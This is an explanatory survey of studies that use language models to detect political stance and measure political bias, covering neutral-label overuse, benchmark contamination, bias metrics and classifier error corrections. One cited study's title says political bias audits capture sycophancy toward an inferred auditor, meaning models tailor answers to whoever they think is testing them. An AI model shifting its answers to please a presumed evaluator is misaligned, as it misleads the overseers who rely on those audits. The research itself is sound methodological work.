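Some models label a text neutral when people see a clear stance. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small models on TweetEval's 280 test tweets about the legalization of abortion. The gold labels are 67.5% against legalization, 16.4% for it and 16.1% "none". With a plain instruction, the models labeled only 27.9% to 43.9% of the tweets as against, and most of the shortfall went to "none".

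Kotte tried three other prompts. One added language about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, another described the model as a labelling function instead of an assistant, and the last let the model reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each model labelled "against".

| Model | Plain | Safety wording | Labelling function | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
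| Mistral-7B | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 |

Even the best result was 13.6 points too low, and no prompt substantially improved the results of all three models. A researcher relying on Zephyr would conclude that only about a quarter of these tweets opposed legal abortion, when the true share was two-thirds.

Kotte suggests that training models to give socially acceptable answers makes them avoid strong political labels. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the three models differ in many ways and the study didn't test versions of them without that training. Another possible explanation is that most of the abortion tweets never name the subject, so a small model may fail to identify their topic.

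Niu and Zhang provide evidence for the second explanation. They sorted the SemEval-2016 test tweets by their index of how much guessing a text requires, which runs from 0 to 1. For tweets scoring between 0.1 and 0.2, GPT-4o-mini answered "none" 1% of the time and was right on 86%. For tweets above 0.8, it answered "none" 75% of the time and was right on 38%. On easy tweets, it instead overused "against". GPT-4o was more accurate overall but used "none" even more often on the hardest tweets.

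Niu and Zhang then tried 15 ways of helping the model on the 187 hardest tweets, including labelled examples, Wikipedia articles and debates between several copies of a model. Methods that encouraged it to infer an indirect stance led it to invent more stances, while methods that encouraged caution led it to answer "none" more often. Both mistakes matter because some hard texts take no side. In VAST, for example, many texts with a high index have a neutral gold label.

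Some other models use the neutral label too rarely. Of the 200 Bangla news articles that Lia and colleagues collected, 72 are neutral. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled only 10% of these. The reported precision and recall imply that Llama 3.3 70B labeled about 45 of the 200 articles neutral, while Qwen3-32B used the label too often, for about 94.

The ZS-CSD results show that models from 2026 also differ in their use of "neutral". Li and colleagues don't report how often each model gave that answer, but their scores and error counts limit the possible range. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly labelled at least 450 texts neutral and missed at most 353 neutral texts, so it overused the label. GPT-5.6 wrongly labelled at most 318 texts neutral and missed at least 302 neutral texts, so it overused the label slightly at most, and may have used it far too rarely. Overuse of "neutral" therefore can't be assumed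 and needs to be checked for each model and dataset.

### How wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

Researchers often care more about totals than about single texts, but a total can be correct even when many labels are wrong. In a separate test on hate speech, Kotte found that Zephyr labelled exactly the right share of tweets as hateful, 43.0%, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors happened to cancel out overall, but they would be unlikely to do so for every group of users or every month.

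Classification errors also distort comparisons. Suppose 60% of the posts on one forum and 50% on another oppose Dana Reyes, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of the posts that oppose her and 80% of those that don't. It will label 56% and 50% of the posts as opposed, shrinking the difference from 10 points to 6. With 400 posts from each forum, the real difference would be statistically significant, but the measured one would not. If the classifier also missed more opposition on one forum, perhaps because users there were more sarcastic, the results could show a difference where none existed.

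*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often researchers reach a false conclusion because of their choice of model, prompt or settings. The paper calls this "hacking", whether it is accidental or deliberate. Eighteen models labelled texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, including stance and ideology tasks, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

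They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a model's conclusion as wrong in three cases:

- The model labels gave a significant difference and the human labels didn't.
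- The human labels gave a significant difference and the model labels didn't.
- Both gave a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

The headline error rate is the average of the rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and the rate for those where they did. It was 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Choosing conclusions at random, with "no difference" chosen half the time, would give a rate of 62.5%. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

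A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so no style of prompt was reliably safer. A dishonest researcher could still try many prompts and report only the one that gave the desired result.

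The human labels are an imperfect standard. The models' error rate approached 70% for barely significant results, but a second group of human annotators might reverse such results too. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma and versions of GPT-4o, all now dated. Better models had a lower risk of error, so the rate for 2026 models is probably below 31%, but high accuracy alone didn't eliminate errors.

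Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways to reduce the risk with human labels. Using 100 human labels alone kept invented differences to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. But a sample of 100 misses many real differences, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also prevented most invented differences, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

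### Contamination

The SemEval-2016 and P-Stance datasets, including their labels, have been public for years. If a language model was trained on the test tweets and their labels, its score partly reflects memorization. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out for models whose developers don't disclose their training data.

Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, pointed out a second way that test data can reach a model. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT partly with material that users had submitted, so testing the model on a dataset could add that dataset to its training data. A December 2022 study had already tested ChatGPT on SemEval-2016 and P-Stance. Aiyappa and colleagues repeated it with later versions to see whether the scores had risen.

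| ChatGPT version | Clinton | Feminist movement | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 |
| January 30, 2023 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 68.3 |
| February 13, 2023 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 |

Scores on the SemEval measure rose by about 9 points on average in January, then fell in February, erasing most of that gain. On P-Stance, the February version scored only 0.26 points higher than the original.

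This test could show that the scores had changed, but not why. ChatGPT may have improved between January and February. The test conditions also differed, because in January the researchers entered many tweets into the same chat, so earlier tweets could influence later answers. A set of new tweets that ChatGPT couldn't have seen would have helped, since a general improvement should raise scores on both new and old tweets. Aiyappa and colleagues state that their result neither proves nor disproves a leak. Their main point is that outsiders can't rule one out in a closed model.

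Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) used FlanT5-XXL because its developers had published a list of its instruction-training datasets, which included neither SemEval-2016 nor P-Stance. The model still matched or beat the best earlier results on both datasets, including those of fine-tuned classifiers. A model can therefore score well without instruction training on the test datasets, although this doesn't show how any other model got its score.

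In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination more directly by rewriting the test texts. For each SemEval-2016 tweet, a language model identified the people and events, looked up recent news about them and rewrote the tweet to include the new facts while keeping its stance. Eleven models from 2023 and 2024 did substantially worse on the new tweets than on the originals. Across five language tasks, the average drop was 5.4% for proprietary models and 3.6% for open ones.

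Contamination would explain the drop, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that new events could also make a stance harder to judge. The rewriting may have added errors too. People who checked 50 of the new tweets rated 96% of them accurate and gave them an average coherence score of 2.56 out of 3.

Zhao and colleagues also leaked test data on purpose, fine-tuning eight open models on the stance training data with and without the test tweets and their labels. Including both tweets and labels raised scores by 5 to 12 points on the original test, but only 1 to 3 points on the rewritten version. Including the tweets without labels changed scores by less than half a point.

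That last result makes contamination through users' questions less worrying, since people testing ChatGPT would normally submit tweets without their labels. Copies of the labelled datasets on the web are a greater concern. VAST has been public since 2020, so the 2026 models may have been trained on it too. But a model that had memorized most of VAST's labels should score far above 78, so memorization probably contributes little to GPT-5.6's score on VAST.

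## Measuring bias from a model's classification errors

A model that labels 80% of texts correctly may still misclassify texts from one political side much more often than texts from the other. Researchers check for this by comparing the model's scores on left-leaning and right-leaning texts. They often infer a text's side from its gold label.

### Three formulas

The simplest measure, which Ng and colleagues use, is

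gap = left F1 − right F1

A positive gap means that the model does better on left-leaning texts.

Equal opportunity, the measure Dubreuil and colleagues use, compares recall for one label at a time:

EO = P(predicted "for" | gold "for", group A) − P(predicted "for" | gold "for", group B)

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It compares supportive texts from one group only with supportive texts from the other, which avoids a serious problem with the F1 gap. Researchers repeat the calculation for "against".

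Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, measure how unevenly a model recognizes the different labels. Their score is the standard deviation of recall across the K labels:

RStd = √( Σ (recall of label i − average recall)² / K )

If a model correctly labels 90% of the "for" texts and 60% of the "against" texts, RStd is 0.15. It would also be 0.15 if the two recalls were swapped, so RStd measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction.

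### A gap that changes direction with the dataset

Ng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, on three datasets. SemEval-2016 and Elections2016 consist of tweets, and Elections2016 covers politicians in the 2016 presidential race. BASIL contains articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and HuffPost, each labeled for its overall leaning.

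Each model received four prompts. The shortest contained the task and the text but not the target. Another added the target, and a third also included an instruction to reason step by step. The last included an instruction to consider the text's political bias before classifying the text's stance, which was meant to reduce any gap.

Eight models and four prompts make 32 pairs of scores per dataset. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's published scores.

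| Dataset | Left / right texts | Left scored higher | Right scored higher | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | 170 / 153 | 31 of 32 | 0 | +0.09 |
| SemEval-2016 | 639 / 1,342 | 29 of 32 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Elections2016 | 690 / 1,111 | 7 of 32 | 24 | −0.20 |

Most models therefore appear to classify left-leaning text more accurately on SemEval-2016 and right-leaning text more accurately on Elections2016. The paper's table of scores clearly shows this pattern, although its text reverses the two results.

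The gap was statistically significant on all three datasets. However, the test treats the 32 pairs as independent evidence, and they all come from the same texts. A significant result therefore shows that models and prompts of this kind share a gap on these tweets, but it is much weaker evidence that the gap would appear on other tweets.

Differences between models were small by comparison. Averaged over datasets and prompts, no model's gap was larger than 0.09 in either direction, and no two models differed significantly. These averages are small partly because the opposite gaps on the two tweet datasets cancel out. Asking models to consider political bias first didn't reduce the gap. On Elections2016, the average gap in favor of the right was 0.16 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.24 with the added question about bias.

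Ng and colleagues conclude that the models are politically biased, mainly because of the data. But a political preference in the models should favor the same side on both sets of tweets, which come from the same period and partly concern the same people. The favored side instead reverses between the two sets, which suggests that something else differs between them.

### Telling a label habit from a political bias

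One such difference is that every left-leaning tweet in the SemEval-2016 data is a "for" tweet and every right-leaning tweet is an "against" tweet. This is because Ng and colleagues counted a tweet as left-leaning if it was for Clinton, feminism, legal abortion or the claim that climate change is a real concern, and as right-leaning if it was against any of these or against atheism.

When all the texts in a group have the same gold label, F1 for that label depends only on recall. The gap on SemEval-2016 therefore compares a model's recall on supporting texts with its recall on opposing texts. A model that tends to answer "for" when unsure will appear to favor the left, even if it has no political preference.

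Adding a candidate from the other side separates the two explanations. Suppose that Dana Reyes is the left-wing candidate in the invented Senate race and Tom Hale the right-wing one, and that a test set has 100 posts supporting and 100 posts opposing each candidate. Model A classifies support more accurately than opposition, whichever candidate the post is about. Model B classifies left-leaning posts more accurately than right-leaning ones, whether they express support or opposition.

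| Posts | Side | Recall, model A | Recall, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Reyes | Left | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Against Reyes | Right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| For Hale | Right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Against Hale | Left | 0.60 | 0.90 |

On the posts about Reyes, the two models are identical, with a gap of 0.30 in favor of the left. Only the posts about Hale tell them apart. With all four rows, a researcher can calculate

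side effect = average recall on left-leaning rows − average recall on right-leaning rows

label effect = average recall on "for" rows − average recall on "against" rows

Model A has a side effect of 0 and a label effect of 0.30, while model B has a side effect of 0.30 and a label effect of 0. The side effect equals equal opportunity averaged over the two labels. SemEval-2016, as Ng and colleagues sorted it, has no left-leaning "against" tweets or right-leaning "for" tweets, so neither effect can be calculated.

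A real model could have both tendencies. On posts about Reyes alone, the measured gap is the side effect plus the label effect, and on posts about Hale alone it is the side effect minus the label effect. With a side effect of 0.10 and a label effect of 0.15, the gap would be +0.25 for Reyes and −0.05 for Hale. The same model would seem to favor the left on the Reyes posts and slightly favor the right on the Hale posts.

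Elections2016 includes both labels on each side, since its right-leaning tweets are either for Trump or against Clinton. This removes the problem only if the mix of labels is similar on both sides. Suppose the left-leaning posts are evenly divided between the two labels, but 90% of the right-leaning ones are against Reyes. Model A would then score 0.75 on the left and 0.63 on the right, a gap of 0.12, even though it has no political preference. Averaging the four rows equally, instead of pooling the posts, avoids this gap.

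Ng and colleagues don't report how many Elections2016 tweets fall into each of the four groups, so the gap of −0.20 could reflect a label habit, a political preference or a mixture. On SemEval-2016, GPT-3.5 was the only model that ever did better on the right, in three cases. On Elections2016, it did better on the left with three of the four prompts. Its gaps were thus mostly the reverse of the other models' on both datasets. A political preference alone would not explain this pattern, but it would occur if GPT-3.5 tended to answer "against", the other models tended to answer "for", and a larger share of the right-leaning tweets than of the left-leaning tweets in Elections2016 expressed support.

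Ng and colleagues published the study in 2025, but all its models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-5.6, from 2026, shows a much smaller imbalance between labels. In tests by Li, Ning and colleagues on VAST and ZS-CSD, its F1 scores on the "for" and "against" labels differed by only 4 points, in opposite directions on the two datasets.

The same ambiguity affects Kotte's results on abortion tweets, where three small models greatly undercounted opposition to legal abortion. Kotte describes this as a drift away from strong positions toward neutral-looking answers, but it could also reflect a left-wing bias. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because abortion was its only target. Adding a target that conservatives usually support, such as gun rights, would help.

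If a balanced design has only one candidate per side, a difference in errors between the sides might reflect what the model has learned about Reyes and Hale personally, so a test needs several people and policies on each side.

### Sentiment and the target

In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues looked for two other sources of error: a model's reliance on a text's emotional tone and its tendency to assume a certain stance toward a particular target. They tested Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on SemEval-2016, P-Stance and VAST.

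To measure the influence of sentiment, they divided each dataset into positive, neutral and negative texts, calculated RStd for each group and averaged the three values. For the second measure, they grouped the texts by target instead. SemEval-2016 already had sentiment labels, and GPT-4 labelled the other two datasets. The table gives the results in percentage points of recall.

| Model and grouping | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance | VAST |
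|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, by sentiment | 17.8 | 23.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-3.5, by sentiment | 27.1 | 23.7 | 28.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, by target | 17.6 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3.5, by target | 22.6 | 5.4 | 28.4 |

P-Stance has only two labels, so RStd is half the difference between their recalls. GPT-3.5's RStd of 23.7 corresponds to an average gap of 47 points between its recall on "for" and "against" among tweets with the same sentiment. Among tweets about the same politician, the gap was only 11 points. Both models tended to answer "for" when a text was positive and "against" when it was negative.

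Some of that imbalance is reasonable, since positive tweets that oppose their target are unusual and people probably find them harder too. But a model that relies on sentiment can show a political gap when the two sides write differently. It will do well on both sides if one mostly praises its own candidate and the other mostly attacks its opponent, but if one side also uses a lot of cheerful mockery, the model will misclassify that side's tweets more often.

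The score for targets is harder to interpret because it includes any general tendency to favor some labels, whatever the target. In the Reyes and Hale example, models A and B both have an RStd of 0.15 for each candidate, so their averages are identical, although only model B treats the candidates differently. Li and colleagues also plotted recall for selected targets after subtracting each label's overall recall. These plots are better evidence because the subtraction removes the general tendency, and they show clearly different patterns for different targets.

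RStd can't be negative, so random variation also pushes it up when a label is rare. Only 11 test tweets in SemEval-2016 oppose the climate claim, and misclassifying one more of them lowers recall for that label by 9 percentage points.

Prompting did not reliably reduce the bias. Telling GPT-3.5 that sentiment could be misleading lowered its sentiment score on SemEval-2016 from 27.1 to 23.8 but raised it on VAST from 28.7 to 30.5. Four worked examples with reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's score on SemEval-2016 to 18.1 but raised Llama 2's from 17.8 to 27.5. Li and colleagues got better results by training a small RoBERTa model to correct the language model's answers. Its training data included texts rewritten to change the tone but keep the stance, and texts rewritten to reverse the stance.

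### Dialect and reading difficulty

Writing style could also produce a gap between political sides, if one side's posts are simpler or more often written in a particular dialect. Dubreuil and colleagues measured the effect of style on five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

A program sorted the P-Stance tweets by dialect into African American English and standard American English. Dubreuil and colleagues divided debate posts and another set of political tweets into four levels of reading difficulty, using a formula based on sentence and word length. They then drew 1,000 random samples in which every group had the same number of texts and the same share of supportive ones. This balancing, which the SemEval-2016 comparison lacked, prevents a model's tendency to favor one label from being mistaken for a difference between groups.

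The average absolute equal opportunity gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across models for reading difficulty, and from 0.04 to 0.09 for dialect. One of the largest gaps was in Mistral's recall for posts opposing marijuana, which was about 0.4 lower on the posts that were easiest to read than on the others. This may mean that the model associates simple writing with support for marijuana. However, only about 180 posts in the dataset oppose marijuana. If about a tenth of those are in the easiest group, as in the dataset as a whole, the recall for that group is based on fewer than 20 posts.

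The abstract says that models associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section reports "very little bias" based on dialect. The results section is closer to the evidence, because the program found only 339 tweets in African American English. Split evenly across three politicians and two stances, they provide about 56 tweets per comparison. A perfectly fair model that correctly classified 80% of them would still show an average gap of about 0.04 by chance, because the average ignores the direction of each gap and so random differences don't cancel out.

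The comparison is even harder when models don't choose a side. Dubreuil and colleagues told the models to answer only "favor" or "against", but Llama gave neither answer for 61% of the P-Stance tweets. If a model fails to choose a side more often for one group, a score that leaves out those texts won't reflect that difference.

### Comparing models on the same texts

Matching left-leaning and right-leaning texts for difficulty is hard. Researchers can instead keep the texts fixed and change the model's politics. If the gap in error rate between left-leaning and right-leaning texts differs between two versions of a model, the difficulty of the texts can't be the whole explanation.

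Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with RoBERTa. They made four versions by training it further on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed potentially hateful texts to test whether ordinary partisan writing alone could cause problems. Most versions moved only slightly on the Political Compass questionnaire. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit, which moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

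Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and all four versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled data and settings for each. The results show that overall scores can miss political differences between models. The versions performed similarly overall but differed significantly in how well they recognized hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular media sources.

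The experiment shows that skewed training data can cause uneven errors, which a comparison of finished models can't establish. It doesn't show whether the errors come from a political preference or from familiarity with certain kinds of text. Left-wing and right-wing forums contain different slang and arguments, so a model trained on one may interpret similar texts more accurately.

More recent studies change a model's politics with a prompt instead of training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models answer the Political Compass questionnaire in the role of 200,000 invented people. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme results and told the model to adopt them while looking for hate speech. In one test, the models judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all with the gold label "hateful". The table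 shows the percentage of these posts that two versions of Llama 3.1 flagged.

| Model and persona | Posts attacking Democrats | Posts attacking Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-wing | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing | 64.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, right-wing | 49.0 | 68.0 |

This is the same kind of two-by-two comparison as the one with Reyes and Hale. In the smaller Llama model, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever party was under attack, so the main difference was their lower threshold for calling something hateful. In the larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-32B, each persona was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. All three models would have looked alike if the test had included only posts attacking Democrats.

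Every post in this test was hateful, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a persona that flagged everything would get a perfect score. On a general hate speech dataset that included harmless posts, personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Qwen's went from 80.8% to 81.3%.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found weaker effects with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. It varied the wording of the instructions and personas as well as the politics, using 300 combinations for each model and political role. On 13,320 posts about groups such as women, Muslims and white people, a model's political role and the wording of its persona each changed the average probability of "hate speech" by a standard deviation of at most 0.13. The models' ability to rank hateful posts above harmless ones varied clearly with the group under attack, averaging 0.57 for posts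 about women and 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, where 0.5 is guessing.

The two studies are compatible because party loyalty is obviously relevant to whether an attack on Republicans seems hateful, but much less relevant to how people judge most posts about Christians or women.

In a separate test, Debevc and colleagues had the models judge whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of their subject. Left-wing personas lowered accuracy by 0.10 and right-wing ones by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for centrist ones. The errors fell on different topics for different personas and did not all go in one direction. With only 30 topics, this is weak evidence at most, but it shows how two personas could have equal accuracy and still treat particular issues very differently.

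### Errors on left-wing and right-wing news

Researchers can also measure how far and in which direction a model misplaces news articles. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, place 1,063 articles on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of their gold labels. The average shift was 0.33 for GPT-5, 0.45 for Claude and 0.21 for Gemini.

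Accuracy was 19.2% on far-left articles and 2.1% on far-right ones, but judging by the number of predictions, the dataset has only 3 far-left articles, compared with 28 far-right ones. Accuracy was also higher on the left in the less extreme categories, which provide better evidence. It was 42% for "left" and 26% for "right", and 31% for "lean left" and 20% for "lean right".

The leftward shift is also partly a product of the dataset. Its right-wing articles have more extreme labels on average than its left-wing ones, so a model that labeled every article centrist would be 0.09 points too far left on average, a third of the measured shift. Labeling many of these articles centrist is also reasonable, because the gold labels describe the outlets rather than the individual articles.

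Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers to political questionnaires predicted its errors on the news articles. They found no significant relationship, but the test is weak, since 25 of the 26 models fell in the same quarter of the Political Compass and so differed little in their opinions.

### When the gold labels are biased

If annotators misread one side's texts more often than the other's, even a perfect model will show a gap in error rates between the two sides. The direction of that gap depends on how researchers sort the texts.

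Suppose 100 posts by registered Democrats support Dana Reyes, a Democrat, and 100 posts by registered Republicans oppose her. Annotators miss the sarcasm in 15 of the opposing posts and label them "for". A model then reads all 200 posts correctly. If researchers take the political side from the gold label, as Ng and colleagues did, the 15 sarcastic posts count as left-leaning. The model matches 100 of 115 labels on the left (0.87) and all 85 on the right (1.00), so it appears to be biased against the left. If researchers instead take the side from the posters' party registration, the model matches all 100 labels on the left (1.00) and 85 of 100 on the right (0.85), so it appears to be biased against the right, although its answers and the labels are the same.

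Biased labels can also hide a gap. A second model that misses the same 15 jokes will match every gold label and show no gap, although it misreads 15% of Reyes's opponents. This risk is particularly high for fine-tuned models, which are trained and tested on labels from the same annotators.

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) points out that when annotators' politics affect their labels, a model with a fixed lean will agree with some annotators more than others. It addresses this by adjusting the model's output to match individual annotators. Comparing the model's output with each party's labels separately also helps with measuring bias. A gap of 0.10 when measured against Democrats' labels and −0.10 against Republicans' mostly reflects whose labels are treated as correct. If the gap is 0.10 against both, the annotators' politics are a less likely explanation.

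Models and people can also rely on the same shortcut when judging ideology. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, sentiment toward politicians influenced both the human and the model labels, so testing a model against those human labels would count much of that influence as correct. The paper warns that models that agree on today's benchmark could fail in opposite directions once a topic stops dividing the parties.

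## Measuring bias by classifying what a model writes

A model that classifies left-wing and right-wing texts equally well may still favor one side in its own writing. To measure this, researchers write prompts on political issues, collect the model's answers, have a classifier label each answer, and compute a bias score from the labels. The classifier can be a small program trained for the task or another language model, called a judge or grader.

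### Why free text replaced forced choices

Early studies didn't need a classifier because they gave models a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass, and made them choose from a fixed list of answers. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) object that people rarely use chatbots this way. They also cite earlier work in which models' forced choices often differed from the positions in their open-ended answers.

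Faulborn and colleagues found a similar discrepancy. One of their prompts asked for a number from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while the others allowed free text. For eight of 11 models, the bias score from the numeric prompt was far from the average score from the other prompts. No simple adjustment would fix this, because the direction of the difference varied by model. The numeric prompt made the chat version of Llama 2 13B look further left and Falcon 7B Instruct look further right.

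Free text is closer to normal use than a numeric answer such as "4", which a program can record without mistakes. But it adds a source of error, because a classifier can mislabel a paragraph full of hedges.

### 88,110 answers from 11 models

Faulborn and colleagues took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Two of the researchers decided whether agreeing with each statement was left-wing or right-wing (Cohen's kappa 0.77). GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version with the opposite political leaning. If a model agrees with both a statement and its opposite, the two answers cancel out.

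Each statement had three versions, and each version came after ten openings, making 30 prompts per statement. The openings included a request for an opinion, a request to judge whether the statement was true, and a blank. Each of the 11 models answered every prompt three times, giving 88,110 answers.

The team first tried labelling the answers with a BART-based entailment model that had not been trained on this kind of text, the method Feng and colleagues used in 2023. Two researchers labelled 264 answers by hand as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Their kappa was 0.68, and they settled their differences by discussion. BART did badly on these answers. One researcher therefore labelled another 1,320, four for each combination of model and prompt, and the team trained a classifier on them.

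They kept only the labels to which the new classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9. On those answers its macro-F1 was 0.93, about twice BART's, and it kept about five times as many answers as BART did. This casts some doubt on earlier bias scores that relied on BART, although BART may have done better on the answers in those studies.

No model was clearly on the right. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, scored near zero. The versions trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, and the most biased were about halfway between the center and the left end of the scale. GPT-4 was close to the center.

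Prompt wording changed some scores a lot. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". Results also depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, but also with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone.

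These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer ones also lean left by default, at least on questionnaires. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in April 2026. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

### Are the dropped answers a random third?

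The 0.9 threshold removed about a third of the answers, leaving 182 of the 264 in the hand-labelled test set. The macro-F1 of 0.93 applies only to the answers that remained.

The third of answers that were removed are unlikely to be a random sample. Faulborn and colleagues report that base models lost a large portion of their answers because the classifier had low confidence in its labels or labelled the answers unrelated. Among the other models' answers, the classifier's confidence was probably lowest for the hedged ones.

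Suppose a model agrees with 40 of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and is neutral on 40. The share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree is 0.20. If the threshold removes 30 of the neutral answers and nothing else, the figure rises to 20/70, or 0.29, and the model looks more partisan than it is. Labelling a sample of the removed answers by hand would show whether this happened.

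The classifier also mislabelled some of the answers it kept. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 51 of the 182 test answers as agreeing, when 55 did, and about 44 as disagreeing, when 39 did. Most of this error should cancel out, because the final score subtracts the figure for left-wing statements from the figure for right-wing ones. It would not cancel if the mistakes were mainly on one side's statements, and the published accuracy figures don't separate the two sides.

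### Do neutral answers count?

The treatment of neutral answers can change a score even when every label is correct. For the model with 40 agreeing, 20 disagreeing and 40 neutral answers, the two common formulas give:

(agree − disagree) / all answers = (40 − 20) / 100 = 0.20

(agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree) = (40 − 20) / 60 = 0.33

Faulborn and colleagues divide by the number of answers, excluding unrelated ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* leaves out neutral texts when it scores documents. It takes the difference between the number of documents that support a policy and the number that oppose it, and divides this by the sum of the two numbers.

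The gap between the formulas grows as a model gives more neutral answers. With two agreeing answers, one disagreeing answer and 97 neutral ones, dividing by all answers gives a score of 0.01, while leaving out the neutral ones gives 0.33. The first score measures how one-sided the model's output is overall, and the second measures which side the model takes when it takes one. The first is probably more useful to chatbot users, since they receive the neutral answers too. For training data, it makes sense to leave neutral texts out, because most documents have nothing to do with any given policy and every dataset would otherwise score near zero. If a paper publishes the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers, readers can calculate either score.

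The training-data study sampled documents from the datasets used to train the Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated strongly with the stances in the models' answers (0.88). This is consistent with models learning their political lean from their training data, but a correlation over eight issues can't establish that they do.

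An unbalanced questionnaire can also bias a score. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing and 20 left-wing statements among the 62 in the Political Compass. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) / 62, or 0.26 to the right. Faulborn and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate share for each side before subtracting.

### How classifier errors become apparent bias

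Suppose a balanced model writes 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning answers. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the left-leaning answers and 70% of the right-leaning ones, and labels the rest neutral. The counts are then 45 left, 35 right and 20 neutral, so the score is (35 − 45) / 100 = −0.10. This 10-point lean to the left comes entirely from the classifier.

Real classifiers have unequal error rates. The training-data study used two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, to label documents as left, right or neutral. On news articles that people had labelled individually, the pair correctly labelled 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If the same was true of the training documents, this error alone would make the data look further right than they are, so it couldn't explain the surplus of left-leaning documents.

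A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the totals. In the example above, 45 / 0.90 and 35 / 0.70 both give 50. Simple division works only if the classifier never labels a neutral answer as left or right. Otherwise the researcher needs the full confusion matrix, which gives one equation for each label. Suppose the same classifier also labels 10% of neutral answers as left, and reports 39 left, 21 right and 40 neutral answers from another model:

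39 = 0.90 × left + 0.10 × neutral

21 = 0.70 × right

40 = 0.10 × left + 0.30 × right + 0.90 × neutral

The corrected counts are 40 left, 30 right and 30 neutral answers, which give the model a lean of −0.10. The uncorrected labels give −0.18.

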